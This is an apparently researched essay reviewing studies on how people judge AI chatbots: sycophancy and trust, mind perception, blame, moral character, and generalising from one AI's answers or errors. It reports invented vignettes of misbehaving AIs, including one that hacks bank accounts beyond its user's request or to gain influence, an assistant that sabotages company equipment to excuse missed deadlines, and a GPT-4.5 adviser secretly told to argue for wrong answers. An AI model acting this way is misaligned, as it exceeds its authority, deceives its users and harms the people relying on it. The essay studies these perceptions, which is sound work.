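The raters may have been right to value courtesy. Naveed and Fain told the objective persona to "push back directly" and to skip "unnecessary praise and filler", and told the sycophantic personas to be warm. Participants then said whether the chatbot had treated their viewpoint respectfully. If the objective persona was brusque, a low rating was accurate. Satisfaction ratings were probably accurate too, since people can hardly be mistaken about whether they enjoyed a conversation. The trust ratings are harder to explain by courtesy, because that question asked about the chatbot's information and reasoning. But Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their design cannot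 separate the effects of tone and agreement.

The imagined-dispute experiment with 804 people helps separate the effect of agreement from that of a pleasant manner. Cheng and colleagues wrote each verdict in two styles, one neutral and one with the casual warmth of a close friend. If people had been rewarding a pleasant manner, the friendly style should have raised ratings whatever the verdict. It had no significant effect of its own on quality, trust or willingness to return, whereas support for the participant's side raised all three. Style mattered only for trust in the chatbot's integrity, which support raised less when the reply was also friendly. These results count against the idea that courtesy explains everything, although friendliness is not quite the same as courtesy, and some people may find it discourteous to be told they are wrong, however tactfully.

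Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, also varied agreement and tone separately. Their 224 participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either shifted to agree with them or kept giving both sides, and that either praised them or kept a neutral tone. With a neutral tone, the chatbot seemed more authentic when it agreed (4.09 out of 7) than when it stayed balanced (3.71). When it praised participants, it seemed less authentic if it agreed (3.55) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). Participants trusted the chatbot more when it seemed more authentic.

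The statistical evidence for this reversal is modest (p = .033), and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising version 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81. Their comments do fit the pattern: twenty-six of those who received both praise and agreement were sceptical, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A participant whose chatbot agreed without praise treated the agreement as an independent opinion. He doubted that it was programmed to agree, and thought "I was making good points".

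Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of sycophancy, validation and a one-sided choice of facts. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, their third experiment found that people enjoyed the conversation mainly because of the validation, while their views became more extreme and more certain mainly because of the one-sided facts. A company could therefore remove the compliments and leave most of the effect on beliefs in place.

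These experiments suggest that courtesy explains part of the objective persona's low respect score, and that agreement by itself raises ratings of quality and trust. Open flattery is easier to spot than agreement.

Agreement can also reduce trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a model, and for some of them the model agreed with factually wrong beliefs. This group chose to trust the model only 58 per cent of the time, and their stated trust fell over the task, while it rose in the comparison group. This was probably because they could tell that some of the answers were false. An annotator can check an answer about a date or a sum, but can judge replies about a quarrel with a sister only by their own opinion of who was right.

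## Inferring a mind, intentions and moral character from a single act

Raters draw on their existing beliefs about chatbots as well as on the answer and how it appears on the screen. Someone who has heard that chatbots care about their users may read a reply quite differently from someone who has heard that chatbots manipulate them.

### What people expect beforehand

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) gave people different descriptions of identical mental health chatbots. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. The 310 participants then talked to it for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend.

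Of those who had heard that the chatbot was caring, 88 per cent believed it, and 79 per cent of the neutral group believed it was neutral. Only 44 per cent of those who had heard the warning thought the chatbot was malicious. The caring group also rated its mental health advice more highly. Nobody had built this chatbot to deceive, so the people who rejected the warning had half an hour of evidence for their view, and their response doesn't necessarily show that people prefer to see the good in a chatbot.

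Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3 and half to a version of ELIZA. The descriptions had more effect with GPT-3. People who thought their chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn, while the opposite happened with suspicious people. The beliefs were partly self-fulfilling, so a user who called GPT-3 caring may have predicted fairly well how it would keep treating them. An annotator who reads a finished answer can't change it in this way, so a description can sway them only by changing how they read the text.

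Descriptions of the technology as a whole also affect what people infer. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI either no video or one of three videos under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as tools for everyday tasks, or as companions that might connect with people. Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

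People who had watched the companion video rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.5 among everyone else. They rated emotional capacities at 2.2, compared with 1.6. Every group rated bodily capacities at about 1.1. The overall effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned. Viewers had inferred the rest themselves, much as Asch's students formed an impression of a whole person from a few adjectives. But they didn't trust the models' output more; their trust averaged 4.3, compared with 4.8 among people who had watched the tool video.

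Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people, who also answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were wrong, and some contradicted themselves. The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but none of the videos changed how often people sided with Theta overall. However, those who had watched the machine video relied on Theta less when its answers were inconsistent.

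Seeing the answers partly weakened the video's influence. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated Theta's cognitive capacities after working with it gave an average of 5.4, compared with 5.8 among those who rated them before. The evidence for this difference is modest (p = .042), but it suggests that a few outputs can correct an impression formed from a description.

### Agency and experience

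In psychology, "mind perception" means attributing mental capacities to something. Psychologists often divide these capacities into agency, which covers planning, self-control and action, and experience, which covers feelings such as pain and pleasure. Freire and colleagues point out that a person can attribute agency to an AI without thinking that it feels anything or that its welfare matters.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant and a corporation. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of them, and rated each from 0 to 100 on agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency. Moral agency combined how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person with how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Moral patiency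 meant how wrong it would be to harm the thing and how much moral concern it deserves.

| What people rated | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 22 | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy: 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner: 5 | Jennie: 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23 | Tesla's self-driving car: 55 | 94 |
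| Moral patiency | Roomba: 18 | Jennie: 36 | 95 |

Jennie came last for agency and first for experience, so people don't place AI systems on a single scale from mindless to human. ChatGPT's rating for experience did not differ significantly from a rock's, yet its rating for moral agency was close to a cat's. People were more willing to hold these systems responsible than to credit them with feelings. Cicero had the highest rating for agency but a fairly low one for moral agency, perhaps because the questions about moral agency concerned harm, and it is much easier to imagine a car hurting someone than a board game player doing so.

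*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative American sample attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. This is compatible with ChatGPT's low score for experience if many people give scores just above zero, since the average can then be very low. How much mind people appear to see in a chatbot therefore depends a good deal on whether researchers count everyone who gives a score above zero or average the scores.

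These ratings are also mostly of a named product, not of anything it has written. Ladak and colleagues mention one study closer to a rater's position. Jacobs and colleagues showed people three brief prompts with ChatGPT's responses, and ratings of both its agency and its experience went up.

### Who gets the blame for a harmful act

Judging that a system can plan is different from judging that it meant to do harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied the second judgement using short invented stories. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money. The AI did so by hacking into bank accounts, which the user had not suggested.

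Participants rated the AI at 80 out of 100 as a cause of the losses and the user at 42. They rated the AI at 78 for blame and the user at 45. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the outcome. They referred to intention or foresight in 26 per cent of their explanations for the ratings, to autonomy in 20 per cent and to the breaking of a norm in 18 per cent.

The next experiment, with 159 people, varied how much the AI decided. In the first version, the user ordered the hacking outright. The second repeated the original story, in which the AI chose the method. In the third, the AI also set its own goal, having concluded that money would increase its influence in society. People blamed the AI far less when it was following orders (47, against 87 for the user) than when it had chosen the method itself (74, against 50). Choosing the goal as well did not increase the blame (73, against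 49), though an AI that seeks power is surely more alarming than one that uses bad means to pursue an innocent goal.

People rated the AI's foresight of the outcome at 52 when the user had ordered the hacking and 69 when the AI had picked the method, even though it carried out the same hack in every version. They seem to have inferred what the AI must have known from its responsibility for the act.

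Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. People gave a blame rating of about 94 to a human who decided to hack banks after an AI had asked for money, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more in either role. They seem to think that a human can refuse an order but an AI has little choice.

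Adding other parties to the story mostly shifted responsibility away from the user. When the story included a developer who had skipped security tests, people held the user less responsible but hardly changed their view of the AI. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing.

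Real disputes about AI harm are usually less clear-cut. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Only 36 per cent gave the AI any of the fault.

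That is far from an average blame rating of 74, but the tasks differed. Nguyen and colleagues had taught their jurors legal tests of fault, and the harms were accidents. Carro and Lagnado's participants read about deliberate theft and rated each party on a separate scale, so they could give everyone a high score. A rater who blames an AI for one terrible act may judge a careless one quite differently.

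Nguyen and colleagues next told the jurors that an AI can't bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In between 27 and 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. So how people assign blame depends partly on whom they can blame, and an AI may get a low blame score only because the question included a better candidate.

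### From one act to a moral character

Judging an agent's character, unlike blaming it for a past act, means predicting what else it would do. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) asked people to predict how an AI that had done one bad thing would behave in unrelated situations, and how other AIs would behave.

Participants read about an assistant, either an AI chatbot or a human, that did calculations, solved problems, and found and summarised information for a department with an important deadline. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This badly disrupted its co-workers' tasks, and many employees were told off for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded specialised software by the standard procedure and everyone carried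 on as usual.

Participants then rated the assistant on twelve items drawn from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into six areas: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and liberty and oppression. Each area had one item about good behaviour and one about bad. For example, participants rated how likely the assistant was to save someone in danger at some risk to itself, or to do something illegal after an authority figure told it not to. They also answered questions about how much moral concern the assistant deserved, and then answered the same questions about a whole group.

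In Study 1 (720 participants), the assistant had no name and the group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In Study 2 (684 participants), the assistant was called Ezal, a name that people in a pilot study had found neither strongly human nor strongly artificial. The story described Ezal as either a human assistant or "a smart artificial assistant". This time everyone rated both AIs in general and humans in general.

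The table gives the average ratings for bad behaviour, where 1 means not at all likely and 7 very likely.

| Who people rated | After the neutral act | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: the chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 |
| Study 1: the human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 |
| Study 1: chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Study 1: human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Study 2: Ezal the AI | 2.38 | 5.17 |
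| Study 2: Ezal the human | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| Study 2: AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Study 2: humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One act of sabotage changed people's average expectations of the assistant across the six areas, most of which have little to do with software or deadlines. People also thought an assistant that had sabotaged its colleagues was less likely to do good things and deserved less moral concern. Manoli and colleagues averaged the items, so their figures don't show whether people expected the saboteur to behave worse in every way or mainly in the ways closest to sabotage, such as cheating and betrayal.

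People judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human. After the sabotage, they expected less bad behaviour from Ezal the AI than from Ezal the human (5.17 against 5.58), and more good behaviour (3.16 against 2.70). Manoli and colleagues write that people judged the chatbot more harshly than the human in Study 1, but the chatbot's averages were better there too. This fits Carro and Lagnado's finding that people blame a human more than an AI for the same decision.

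The "double standard" in the paper's title refers to how people judged the groups. In Study 1, the sabotage lowered people's opinion of both groups of assistants, with no significant difference between them. In Study 2, it lowered their opinion of AIs in general but had no detectable effect on their opinion of humans in general. But people had started with a better opinion of AIs, and even after reading about the sabotage they expected less bad behaviour from AIs (3.61) than from humans (4.15).

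Study 2 gave the assistant a name, widened the group being rated from assistants to everybody, and had people rate humans and AIs side by side. Any of these differences might explain why the ratings of humans didn't fall. I wouldn't expect a story about one dishonest assistant to change many people's view of the whole human race, whether or not the assistant had a name.

### From one AI to the others

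How far should one AI's behaviour change a person's view of the rest? Suppose G is the person's uncertainty about how AIs in general behave, and I is how much they think individual AIs differ from one another, both measured as variances. If both follow a bell curve, then whenever their view of one AI moves by some amount, their view of AIs in general should move by a fraction s of it, where

s = G / (G + I).

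The same fraction applies to their view of another AI they haven't seen. It is large if they think AIs are much alike, which makes I small, or if they know little about AIs in general, which makes G large.

Dividing the table's change for the group by its change for the individual gives a rough estimate of s. In Study 2, this is 1.10/2.79, or 0.39, for AIs and 0.10/2.88, or 0.03, for humans. Ratings on a seven-point scale aren't exact measures of belief, but the gap is large. It needn't reflect prejudice against AIs. People have met thousands of humans, so they learn almost nothing about the species from one more, but someone who has dealt with only a few AIs has good reason to learn more from each.

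Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested the other explanation, that people think AIs are alike. Their 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, concerned errors, mostly in government services, rather than immoral acts. In one study, people read an adapted news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32 because of either an algorithm or a person. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky was to miscalculate. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

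In another study, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and this perceived similarity statistically accounted for most of the difference in expected errors. Scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference to the effect, which also appeared among people who worked or had trained in technology.

Longoni and colleagues then told some participants that each state's algorithms are trained by different contractors and so have very little in common. The expected error rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer significantly different from the rating for a person. The instruction came close to giving people the answer, so the result may be weak evidence of how readily they would reach it alone. But a general dislike of algorithms should have survived the instruction, so the result is evidence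 against that explanation. The gap also disappeared when a human would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in different settings, which again found that people generalise more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. The paper attributes this to a different cause, the belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. That belief would explain why people expect the same system to repeat a mistake. They would expect it of a different system only if they also thought both systems shared the flaw, so the two explanations may complement each other.

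Companies often build several AI products on one underlying model, and a defect in that model can appear in all of them. Models from different companies also resemble each other in some ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reviews evidence that they give strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts, and that their answers on standard creativity tests are more alike than those of different people. It attributes this partly to shared designs and training practices.

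If a chatbot sabotaged a task because of a training method that many companies use, it would be reasonable to worry about their chatbots too. There would be little reason to worry about other models, or even the same model elsewhere, if it was following one customer's hidden instructions. Two models can write similar poems and still handle a deadline differently, so similar answers to creative prompts aren't enough to show that one model's sabotage predicts another's. A chatbot shares hardly any training with a benefits calculator or a robot vacuum cleaner, although people asked about "AIs, in general" may be thinking of all three.

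A rater looking at one output usually can't tell which of these cases applies. The spread from one AI to another could matter especially for annotators, who judge many outputs in a row, often without knowing which model wrote them. One alarming answer might make them more suspicious of the next model's answer, though none of these experiments tested that.

### What the stories supply

Readers of a vignette can be told what an AI intended, but raters of real outputs usually have to guess. Manoli and colleagues' story states that the assistant acted deliberately and explains why, and Carro and Lagnado write out the reasoning of their most autonomous AI. When a real chatbot deletes a file, raters seldom have a reliable account of the cause, which could be a misread request, a software fault or an instruction they never saw. Users face the same problem when they decide whether a wrong answer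 was a mistake or a lie, as do researchers when they claim that a model was scheming. The experiments show what people conclude once they accept that an AI meant harm, but much less about how often people would reach that view from the output alone.

Context could also change the verdict. Carro and Lagnado note that a person who gives an AI a seemingly malicious instruction, such as to hack a bank, might be testing the AI's safety as part of their job.

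Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18 per cent of their recruits, mainly for failing a check on whether the assistant in the story was an AI or a human, so those who remained may have been unusually attentive. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading, so we don't know whether their lower opinion of AIs would last a week or persist after a few ordinary, helpful answers. Chen and colleagues' result with Theta gives some reason to doubt that it would, although that result concerned mental capacities, not morals.

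Another limit is that Ezal doesn't exist, so nobody can check its other behavior to see whether people were right to expect cheating or betrayal from it.

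## From a few answers to a belief about ability and reliability

Beliefs about a model's ability are easier to check than beliefs about its morals, because researchers can put questions to the model and count the right answers. Someone who watches a chatbot solve a physics problem will probably expect it to manage long division too, and may or may not be right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the "human generalization function" and write it as

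b(x | x′, f).

Here f is the model, x′ is a question whose answer the person has seen, and x is another question. The value of b is the probability the person now gives to the model answering x correctly. Their belief before seeing any answers was b(x | f), and the difference between the two is how much the answer to x′ changed their belief. A person who sees a model get 12 × 9 wrong might lower their expectation for long division from 0.8 to 0.3 and leave their expectation for Japanese literature unchanged.

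### How a better model can do worse in use

These beliefs affect how well a model performs in practice, because people choose what to ask it. Vafa and colleagues express performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

a sum over all questions. The term t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The term h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are x, and it depends on what the user thinks the model can do. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, so a model that can answer everything a rival can, and more besides, never scores lower than the rival. In use, it can.

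Suppose two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Users of the first model soon see that it is good only for arithmetic, ask it nothing else and get no wrong answers. Users of the second see it handle multivariable calculus, assume it can do the simpler kind, and ask it about all three subjects. If they divide their questions equally, a third of the answers will be wrong.

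Those users may still prefer the second model, since it correctly answers two kinds of question instead of one. Whether they are better off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and a wrong answer about a drug dose could be much worse.

Researchers use the word "jagged" for this kind of unevenness, where a model does well on one task and badly on another that people see as similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that users can't see at first where the weak spots are, so a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively.

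### Which answers change people's minds

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used test collections, covering school subjects, professional subjects such as law, and reasoning puzzles. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions, and the survey collected 18,972 judgements in total.

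In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs, most judgements didn't change. That makes sense if people think of abilities as fairly separate, since a correct answer about a sitcom is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed more of those in later rounds. The full set of judgements therefore overstates how often people generalise from a randomly chosen answer.

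When people did change their minds, they did so in fairly regular ways. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT picked out the one that had about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent of the time) than after a right one (32 per cent). In one example, it predicted that seeing a model answer a basic question about colour correctly would do little to change people's expectations of it in chemistry, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change them.

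Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the answers of eight models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. In one of the mismatches, Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, correctly tracked which position a football player ended up in after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could do the same for a teammate, but it got the teammate's position wrong in an almost identically worded problem.

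GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when the scoring gave equal weight to right and wrong answers. When the scoring instead reflected a cautious user, who would rely on a model only if 99 per cent sure, GPT-4 came last, which suggests that people expected too much of it on the questions it got wrong. But GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, a small gap that is hard to establish with 500 sampled pairs of questions. The comparison also used BERT in place of people. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more, and all eight models are now old.

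### Why an easy failure seems so telling

To explain these patterns, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI much as an examiner judges a pupil. People assume that the AI has one general level of ability in a subject and that tasks range from easy to hard. They judge the difficulty of each task from their own experience, assuming that what is hard or easy for humans is hard or easy for the AI, which Dreyfuss and Raux call "human projection".

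An invented example shows why the examiner's way of thinking makes some answers count for more. Suppose an able pupil fails 2 per cent of easy questions and 50 per cent of hard ones, while a weak pupil fails 20 per cent and 80 per cent. An examiner who thinks a new pupil equally likely to be either sees one answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the pupil is able becomes:

| What the examiner sees | Probability that the pupil is able |
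|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 9% |
| Fails a hard question | 38% |
| Passes an easy question | 55% |
| Passes a hard question | 71% |

Able pupils rarely fail easy questions and weak pupils rarely pass hard ones, so either result is strong evidence about a pupil's ability. The same reasoning fails for an AI if able AIs don't reliably get right the questions that people find easy.

Projection can be partial. In the formal model, the difficulty that someone perceives for the AI is

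λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who judges entirely by human difficulty.

#### Predicting success at mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each problem was for humans by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. They also gave every problem to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82 per cent right. It failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

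Participants then earned small bonuses for accurate predictions. One group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on each problem, and another group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, predicted success fell by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed with human difficulty. People gave it around a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easiest and underestimated it on the hardest.

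Dreyfuss and Raux think the slope is shallower for ChatGPT partly because people consider machines good at mathematics, so the shallower slope may not mean that people project only halfway. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other humans, the slope for humans was also shallow, at about −0.35.

Participants next saw how the person or ChatGPT had done on one problem, then revised their prediction for another. As the theory predicts, a success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard for humans, and a failure lowered them more if the problem was easy for humans. For ChatGPT, this projection of human difficulty was about twice as strong after a success (0.16 points of belief for each point of difficulty) as after a failure (0.08). A 70-point difference in difficulty therefore changed the effect of a success on belief by around 11 points, and the effect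 of a failure by around 5.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from its flat record in mathematics. Performance is still uneven, though, and *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that leading models fail at tasks people consider simple or routine. People have also had three more years to get used to chatbots, so they may project more or less than they did in 2023.

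#### A human-like assistant and a "black box"

If people project because an AI seems human, a less human presentation should reduce the error. In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 59 people an AI called "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They showed 58 others the same AI as a "black box", described without any reference to a person.

For each of 60 mathematics problems, participants chose whether to give it to a human or to the AI, then saw whether the one they chose had solved it. Humans solved 78 per cent of the easier set and 23 per cent of the harder set, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. The best policy was therefore to use humans for the easier problems and the AI for the harder ones. But someone who thinks of ability as a single general trait will find it strange that the AI does better than humans only on the harder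 problems, and will be tempted to use it for all the problems or none.

For their final policy, 34 per cent of people with Morgan chose to use the AI for both sets, compared with 15 per cent of those with the black box. Only 55 per cent of people with Morgan chose the best policy, compared with 73 per cent of those with the black box. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in over-use remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

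In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, fewer people again over-used the black box, but participants were no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many had misjudged which set was harder for humans, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The difference in over-use (34 versus 15 per cent) is therefore better supported than the improvement in good choices.

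#### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

People may also assume that texts they see as similar are similar to an AI. In the summer of 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting site ParentData.org. Dewey matched each question to an answer from a stock that humans had already checked. When it failed, it usually gave a good answer to a different question from the one asked.

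Some of these failures look more forgivable than others. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to fit it, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both are useless to that parent, but a person who misheard the question could have given the first answer. The researchers found five pairs of real failures that parents rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable.

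They then showed 905 current or expectant parents three useful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. Half of the parents saw useless answers of the reasonable kind, and the rest saw the strange kind. In the first group, 49 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent in the second. The strange errors reduced trust in the chatbot by about 75 per cent more than the reasonable ones did. Within three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the first group and 1.3 per cent of the second had used the chatbot, but that is only about 15 people against 6.

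Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the gap in their trust can't reflect a difference in its accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether strange errors are a bad sign in chatbots generally, which would require comparing many of them. Strange errors even have an advantage, since someone who asked about car seats wouldn't act on advice about baby food by mistake.

### An experiment that found little effect of difficulty

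A later experiment suggests that people don't always penalise an AI for failing at easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

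More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not significant. In a questionnaire, though, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI's usefulness more than errors on hard ones did (p = .036), so difficulty may have slightly affected opinions without changing what people would pay.

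Anthis and colleagues explain this by separating two things that might matter to users: whether a tool's strengths match what they expected, and how clearly they can see what those strengths are. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it does. In the diagram experiment, the errors all fell at one end of the range and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so even an odd pattern was easy to learn.

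There may also be a simpler reason. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, and most people could draw any of them, so a tool that fails on seven boxes may look about as foolish as one that fails on three. The mathematics problems varied more in difficulty, from sums that nearly everyone can do to ones that most adults get wrong.

### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

Someone who uses one chatbot for grammar, travel and general knowledge needs to judge its reliability in each one separately. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people do this. They gave 240 Americans ten trials of each of three tasks with the same assistant. Without telling the participants, the researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar checks, 60 per cent on trip planning and 90 per cent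 on questions about pictures. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

Participants partly carried their estimates over from one task to the next. If someone's final estimate for one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. A simpler analysis gave 4 points, probably because some people are more trusting than others throughout. A participant who went from pictures to grammar therefore began with high expectations for the task the assistant was worst at.

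Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational, which seems a bit strict. Participants could not have known that the researchers had set each accuracy separately, and a system that is careless with one task may well be careless with the next. Differences in setup may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that most answers change no beliefs about other questions. Their participants saw a single answer from an unnamed model, whereas those in the Biswas study had spent ten trials with one assistant and formed an opinion of it. People also carry moral judgements from one AI to others, as the story of the office saboteur showed.

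Within each task, people learned in the right direction but slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian learner, whose belief m should change after trial t by

(outcome − m) / (n + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of past trials that the person's initial belief is worth. Someone who starts at 70 per cent, with a belief worth nine trials, should drop by 7 points after an initial wrong answer. The researchers estimated n by asking people beforehand what they would think after a right answer and after a wrong one. On average, people's beliefs moved only about half as far as the formula required.

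People who thought the assistant was more accurate gave it more of the work, and people who felt confident in their own ability gave it less.

### When nobody says who was right

Participants in that experiment always learned the correct answer, but most chatbot users don't, since they tend to ask about things they don't already know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested how much this matters.

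Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" adviser always argued for the wrong one. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

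| Last question and form of advice | Did participants learn the correct answers? | Gave way to helpful adviser | Gave way to unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had confidently got right, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had confidently got right, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
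| One they had confidently got right, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One they had confidently got right, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

People learned to trust the helpful adviser more than the unhelpful one when they got feedback. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38 and 48 per cent is not statistically significant). The figures for unsure participants come from two separate experiments, but the other rows come from a third, in which the researchers assigned feedback at random.

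The 67 per cent figure comes from conversations in which the adviser argued for a wrong answer, against people who had been about 95 per cent confident of the right one. They had learned from feedback that the adviser was reliable, and their trust then led two-thirds of them to make a mistake.

#### Why four wrong answers made no difference

Participants who got no feedback had little basis in the opening conversations for telling helpful advisers from unhelpful ones. Every adviser agreed with two of a participant's confident answers and disagreed with two. The researchers had picked the questions so that two of these four answers were right and two were wrong. Helpful advisers agreed with the two right answers, and unhelpful ones agreed with the two wrong answers. To a participant who believed all four of their own answers, both kinds of adviser seemed to be right on two of the four questions.

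The only remaining clue was the quality of the arguments, and participants noticed it. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, people who disagreed with the adviser in the opening conversations gave way to the helpful one 83 per cent of the time and to the unhelpful one 53 per cent of the time. Afterwards they rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet they followed both equally on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

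In everyday use, people's confident beliefs are probably right more than half the time. If an adviser kept contradicting those beliefs, people could therefore tell that it was unreliable sooner than they could in this study. Because the study used tricky questions, people were wrong in 45 per cent of the answers they gave with at least 90 per cent confidence.

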